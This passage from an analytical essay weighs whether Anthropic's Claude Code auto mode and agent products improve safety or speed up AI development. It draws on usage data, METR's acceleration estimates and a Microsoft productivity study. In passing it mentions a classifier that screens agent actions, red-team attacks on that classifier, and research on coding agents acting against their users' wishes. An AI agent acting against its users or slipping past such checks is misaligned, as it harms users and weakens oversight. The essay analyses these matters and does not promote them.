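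The other detail is that Anthropic extended auto mode to Claude apps in October. It had published data only for Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers with version control to fall back on. Anthropic says it used what it learned there to strengthen auto mode in all its products. But someone who sends email through a Claude app can't undo a message the way a programmer undoes an edit. Yan's experiment is closer to that situation, and having a model review actions gave people no advantage in it. The model passed every unrequested action to the participant for a decision, and participants blocked 53.9% of them, slightly fewer than people who decided on every action themselves. In auto mode the classifier usually decides, so Yan's result shows only that Anthropic's figures for programmers may not carry over to the apps, not that the classifier will fail there.

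Both readings are probably partly right. The evidence that constant prompts protected programmers badly is strong, because the usage records, the experiment and an independent survey all support it. The evidence that auto mode was the right replacement is weaker, and commercial pressure probably affected which alternatives Anthropic considered. Asking for approval only before irreversible actions, with a sandbox on by default, might have protected people better while interrupting them only slightly more often. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted something similar, a check-in before changes to critical or security-sensitive code.

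Better evidence could separate the two readings. Anthropic could assign new users at random to Manual mode, auto mode, or a sandbox with a few well-chosen prompts, and have outsiders grade a random sample of all their sessions. If auto mode still caused the least harm, the case that experience had corrected the rule would be much stronger. Anthropic's response to unwelcome data would also help. A company with a commercial motive would keep moving its defaults towards fewer interruptions, while one that followed the evidence would sometimes add them back, for instance by restoring prompts in the apps if harm increased there. Anthropic has made some small moves in that direction. It now starts more of its automated runs in Manual mode, and it has designed the classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, even when the user asks for it.

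### Could shared data replace owning the product?

Most of the facts that only Anthropic could supply were counts, which a company can publish without revealing anyone's code. Other developers could learn a lot from the share of prompts that users approve, broken down by type of action, and the share of sessions in which users turn the prompts off. Outsiders already use such figures. Wu, Wermke and colleagues drew on an Anthropic study of millions of Claude Code sessions, which found that experienced users let the agent act automatically more often but also interrupted it more often. Those users may have replaced approval of each step with a different kind of supervision, which an approval rate alone would not show.

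A weakness of published counts is that the company decides what to publish and when. Anthropic released its detailed figures in the post that defended its new default. They may be accurate, but a reader can't know whether unpublished figures counted against that default. Agreeing on a fixed set of measures in advance and publishing them on a schedule would largely solve this. A standards body could define the measures, and a large customer or a regulator could ask for them.

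Data on harm is harder to share than counts, because someone has to read the session to judge whether the agent did damage, and sessions contain private code and sometimes passwords. Anthropic limited its analysis to accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Researchers outside the companies have also begun to study real sessions. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of how coding agents act against their users' wishes, based on 20,574 sessions. Collections like that could support many of the same studies, though they are unlikely to include the failures that people would most like to keep private.

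The cleanest test of a permission rule is to change a default and watch what happens, which an outsider can't do with shared data alone. The test requires a widely used agent, but not necessarily one that the researcher owns or that anyone sells. An open-source project with many users could randomly offer new users one of two defaults, if they agreed to report the results. A research institute could also design the trial and have a vendor run it, provided the institute chose the measures and could publish whatever it found. Apollo's secret attacks already gave an outsider that kind of control over one test of auto mode.

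## How much each route speeds up agent development

A company that runs a popular agent learns things about safety rules that outsiders struggle to learn. The same product may also speed up the development of dangerous AI systems, and a developer who sells it for the sake of safety has to weigh that risk against the value of better rules.

### Three kinds of acceleration

Acceleration is the difference between what happened and what would have happened anyway. Suppose a million programmers start using a new agent, but 900,000 of them would otherwise have started using a rival's agent that month. The launch added 100,000 users. If those 100,000 would otherwise have started six months later, the launch only gave them six extra months of use.

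A developer can speed up three different things:

- **Frontier capability.** The most capable models arrive sooner, because researchers have better tools or more computing power.
- **The spread of agents.** More people use agents of a given ability, or hand them more of their work.
- **Money and talent.** Customers, investors and skilled staff move into AI, and they pay for or build whatever comes next.

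Safeguards help most with early adoption, because agents can reach people with good defaults. They help little with early gains in capability, because permission settings can't make up for a model that arrives a year before anyone knows how to control it. Money and talent speed up both capability and adoption after a delay, so their effect is hard to measure and easy to leave out.

### What agents add to programmers' output

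Anthropic reports that, among Claude Code adopters on its Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). But those users chose auto mode. Programmers who run several agents at once gain the most from fewer interruptions, and they would probably have shipped more code in any mode. Anthropic doesn't mention adjusting for this.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), another Anthropic article, adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This measures Claude's independence, not its output, since many of the interruptions may have lasted only seconds.

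Microsoft has better data. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers there who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of 5 January 2026. They used the output of colleagues who used neither tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would otherwise have merged. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a confidence interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain did not clearly fade. The researchers also ran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, so the adopters weren't already pulling ahead.

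That check can't rule out that some engineers tried an agent because they expected a busy spring. Counting merged pull requests also favors small, frequent changes and may miss a loss of quality. The researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a comparison of open-source projects, suggests that the gain from agents depends on what a team used before. Projects whose first AI tool was an agent made about 36% more commits and added 77% more lines of code. Projects that already used an AI code editor made 3% more commits and added 6% fewer lines, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The code became more complex in both groups. A team that already has AI in its editor may therefore gain much less from an agent than the headline figures. But the Microsoft engineers still merged more, even though they had used Copilot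 in their editors for years.

Randomised trials avoid the bias from who chooses to adopt AI tools, but developers can still bias them by withholding tasks. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools made 16 experienced open-source developers 19% slower. It began a second trial that August, and METR (2026) reported that ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, while 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable because 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty by hand, so the trial probably understates the gain.

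Self-reported gains are higher than measured ones. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent estimated a change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, though METR gives reasons to doubt an effect that large. The measured evidence fits better with a gain of about 10% to 25% for an ordinary programmer who adopted an agent in early 2026. Heavy users may gain more. The same Microsoft engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks without one, but they may have had easier work in those weeks.

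### AI research itself

A 25% increase in code output at an AI laboratory could bring dangerous models much closer, because each generation of models would help build the next. The same increase at a payroll company has little effect on how soon such models arrive.

In late 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the first detailed outside estimate. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4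 times when models from other developers are included.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more dramatic but less useful figure, reporting that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what that means for research. Faster coding can raise output only so far if other work, such as deciding what to test, holds engineers up. An engineer who spends half the day coding, and who still has to do the same amount of other work for each piece of code,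 can at most double their output even if coding takes no time. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers are also doing the other work faster, or that much of the extra code is worth less than the old code. Kwa's colleagues disagree about how to model this.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a formal threshold for this kind of speed-up. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses it when overall capabilities progress reaches, or looks set to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

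Selling an agent may have little direct effect on its maker's research, since Anthropic's researchers, for example, could use their own agent even if nobody else could buy it. But selling it gives other people the same help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent up to eight hours making a model-training script run faster, using one of two Claude models that METR assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. The pilot compares two models rather than an agent with no agent, but any laboratory that buys the newer model may get a similar gain. Nuro, a self-driving company, already runs Claude Code overnight on research tasks. Vorwerck describes agents that study the system's errors, propose a fix, run experiments and leave finished pull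 requests for the morning.

Shipped agents also speed up development by bringing in revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. He put OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten. These figures cover everything the companies sell, not just agents, and some of Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Still, a successful agent probably contributes more to frontier capability through its revenue than through anything it does on a customer's computer.

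### Who else was building agents

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as an early preview. It had plenty of company:

| Coding agent | Maker | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | Open-source project | 2023 |
| Devin | Cognition | Announced March 2024 |
| OpenHands, first called OpenDevin | Open-source project | March 2024 |
| SWE-agent | Princeton researchers | April 2024 |
| Cline, first called Claude Dev | Open-source project | Mid-2024 |
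| Cursor's agent | Anysphere | November 2024 |
| Copilot's agent mode | GitHub | Preview, early February 2025 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Late February 2025 |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | April 2025 |
| Gemini CLI | Google | June 2025 |

Programmers could therefore have used a coding agent in 2025 even if Anthropic had never made one. GitHub released its version a few weeks before Claude Code and could reach millions of people on its own. OpenAI released its command-line agent within two months of Claude Code, so it probably did not start the work in response. In its first year, Claude Code sped up the spread of coding agents by months rather than years.

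The Microsoft study shows how easily one agent can replace another. Shortly after it ended, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw most engineers' Claude Code licences and move them to Copilot CLI. The study's figures suggest that the switch was unlikely to reduce their output. Engineers merged 11.4% more pull requests in weeks when they used Claude Code than in weeks without a tool, and 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI. The study doesn't establish why the gains differed, and engineers who used only one of the tools may have done different work.

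Three facts weaken this argument. The first is that some early agents ran on Anthropic's models, including Cline, which was originally called Claude Dev. If Anthropic had sold no models, those products would have had to use others, and in 2024 they might have worked less well. The argument is therefore a much stronger defense of Claude Code than of Anthropic as a whole.

Agents also spread from colleague to colleague. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that an engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it. Similar people tend to work together, so the figure overstates the influence of colleagues. But if colleagues have some influence, each new user brings in others, and a popular product can enlarge the whole market as well as its own share.

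Finally, rivals respond to successful products. Copilot CLI became generally available a year after Claude Code launched, so its existence in 2026 is poor evidence of what Microsoft would have built without Claude Code. Every company in a race can also claim that others would have built the product anyway. Each can be right about the others while together they produce a pace that none would have chosen.

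Before auto mode shipped, Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, had begun building a similar tool. It sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90%, and it passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. He dropped the project when auto mode arrived. Nuro would therefore have had fewer interruptions even without Anthropic, but Zhou's design would have kept a person in charge of the sensitive 10%. Auto mode usually leaves those decisions to a classifier. Zhou now runs three or four sessions at once, and he told Vorwerck, in an article meant to promote the feature, that only auto mode makes his overnight work possible.

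### The chatbot Anthropic held back

In a transcribed interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic passed up a chance to start the chatbot boom. Just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the company delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was and did not want to "kick off a race". This is his own account, given in answer to a question about whether the company's mission was just marketing.

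The delay postponed the public race by only about two or three months. Anthropic opened Claude to business customers in March 2023. If the six-month delay ended then, Claude could have appeared around September 2022, two or three months before ChatGPT. This may be an overestimate, because a little-known company's chatbot might not have caused the same excitement.

The cost was larger. Amodei said the decision had "real commercial consequences", and ChatGPT had tens of millions of users by the time the public could use Claude. He also said it set the company's culture, a claim outsiders can't easily check. The decision doesn't seem to have influenced any competitor. Anthropic appears not to have publicised it at the time, so rivals may not have known about it. Amodei could later cite it to sceptical audiences as evidence of good faith.

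This episode supports both sides of the argument about acceleration. Another company released a chatbot within months, as defenders of building would predict. But Anthropic gave up a very valuable opening and was still among the leading companies three years later. If influence over norms depends on staying at the frontier, as the race to the top assumes, then Anthropic kept that influence despite holding back once. A developer who says it can't wait a few months would need to explain why Anthropic could.

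Anthropic has since tried smaller delays. It held back its Mythos-class models for several months in 2026, and on 30 November Amodei announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to improve later models. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that the company is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors did not treat these delays as expensive.

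The 14-day waits may be too short to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude once AI starts improving itself, which would make the waits add up to 84 days. The announcement does have one advantage over the 2022 decision: it is public and specific, so a rival or a legislator could adopt it, and critics can tell whether Anthropic keeps to it.

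### Guidance and standards accelerate too

Engineering advice speeds up agent development a little by teaching people to build better agents. Nobody has measured how much faster Java programmers built AI systems after Spring turned Anthropic's workflow patterns into code. The patterns were simple enough for good teams to find by themselves, so the code probably saved many teams weeks of trial and error each.

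Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that it believes technical information about model training speeds up AI development. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to withhold such information, but the worry about acceleration is reasonable, and it also applies, though less strongly, to engineering advice.

Standards can be designed to speed up the spread of agents. NIST wants its initiative to ensure that agents are "widely adopted with confidence". It also wants to reduce barriers to shared protocols. Such protocols save developers work, as MCP did before NIST became involved. Nobody has a good estimate of how many cautious buyers would adopt agents because of a security standard.

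Regulation is the only route that can also slow agent development. The Commerce Department's withdrawal order kept Anthropic's best models off the market for almost three weeks in June, longer than the company's new waiting period. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to all frontier companies in a country at once, so they would not have to fear losing ground to domestic rivals, though they could still fear losing it to foreign ones.

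### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows how the safety gains from a route trade off against the extra use it causes. The numbers below are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that the harm agents cause is proportional to

(1 + g)(1 − sa)

Here g is the agent use that a route adds, as a share of the use there would have been anyway, s is the share of harm that a safeguard prevents in an agent that has it, and a is the share of agents that have it. Suppose a safeguard prevents half the harm (s = 0.5) and 30% of agents already have it (a = 0.3). If nobody does anything, g is zero and harm is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85.

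Now suppose a developer launches a popular agent with the safeguard, and rivals copy it until 60% of agents have it. Harm per unit of use falls from 0.85 to 0.7, but the launch also increases use by some fraction g. Total harm falls if g is less than about 21%, the point at which (1 + g) × 0.7 equals 0.85, and rises if g is greater. Published guidance might persuade fewer developers, raising the share to 40%, and add only 2% to use.

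| Route | Share of agents with the safeguard | Added use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Guidance | 40% | 2% | 0.816 |
| Product, modest added use | 60% | 15% | 0.805 |
| Product, more added use | 60% | 20% | 0.84 |

The product does better than the guidance if the amount it adds to the world's agent use (g) is 15%, and worse if g is 20%. The two are equal at just under 17%. A developer would need to know g to within a few percentage points to choose between them, and no existing study estimates it nearly that precisely. Microsoft's 24% measures how much more code adopters produced, so it is not an estimate of g.

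The break-even point depends a lot on the other assumptions. The product breaks even at about 7% added use if the safeguard prevents only 20% of harm, and at 46% if it prevents 80%. A company that says rivals would have built agents anyway should also consider whether they would have built the safeguards. If other developers were reaching the same idea, and the share of agents with the safeguard would have risen to 50% without the launch, the product gets credit only for the increase from 50% to 60% and again breaks even at about 7% added use.

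Auto mode doesn't fit neatly into the formula because it raises both s and g. Its classifier is supposed to prevent harm, but it also removes interruptions, which lets people give agents far more to do.

The formula's largest omission is lost research time. Safety researchers need years to learn how to control more capable systems, and a product that brings those systems forward leaves them less time. The formula can include this by adding some harm for each month lost. At 15% added use, the product lowers harm by 0.045, from 0.85 to 0.805. If the harm from lost time exceeds 0.045, the launch does more harm than doing nothing. If it exceeds only 0.011, the product is still worse than the guidance, assuming the guidance takes away no research time. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone will put the harm of losing a month far above either number.

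AI also speeds up safety research, which might make up for some of the lost time, but how much depends on how a company divides its resources. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

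The model also treats harm as proportional to use, which suits small, repeated harms such as deleted folders better than a single catastrophe. It leaves out the benefits people get from agents and assumes that the extra agents are no more capable than the old ones.

### Whether any norm could be worth it

Some critics reject this kind of accounting altogether. They argue that building systems that might cause human extinction is wrong, and that better permission prompts don't count in its favour, just as a person may not kill someone because a crueller killer was on the way. Häggström replies to Amodei that the driver in the fog has to stop the car, because even a careful driver who keeps going is still heading for the edge.

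The usual reply is that the comparison with killing fails because a victim normally lives if the would-be killer refrains, whereas if one company stops building AI, others carry on and may build the same systems with less care. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its commitment to pause. On this view, a developer has to consider what would change if it stopped.

Critics can accept that question and still answer it differently. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and small teams have made many of the breakthroughs, so losing one company might slow the field more than its market share suggests. A company that closed a business worth billions because the technology was too dangerous would also frighten the public and its rivals' staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the outcome isn't fixed, because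 the laboratories could choose to stop, or others could stop them. In June, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic itself had asked AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

The argument that others would have built it anyway is much stronger for coding agents than for frontier models. By February 2025 programmers could choose among half a dozen agents, so one more made little difference to whether agents would spread. Very few organisations could have trained the model inside Claude Code. Anthropic's decision to train and sell models therefore needs a better defence than its decision to build an agent around one, but the two decisions are hard to separate because revenue from the agent helps fund the next model.
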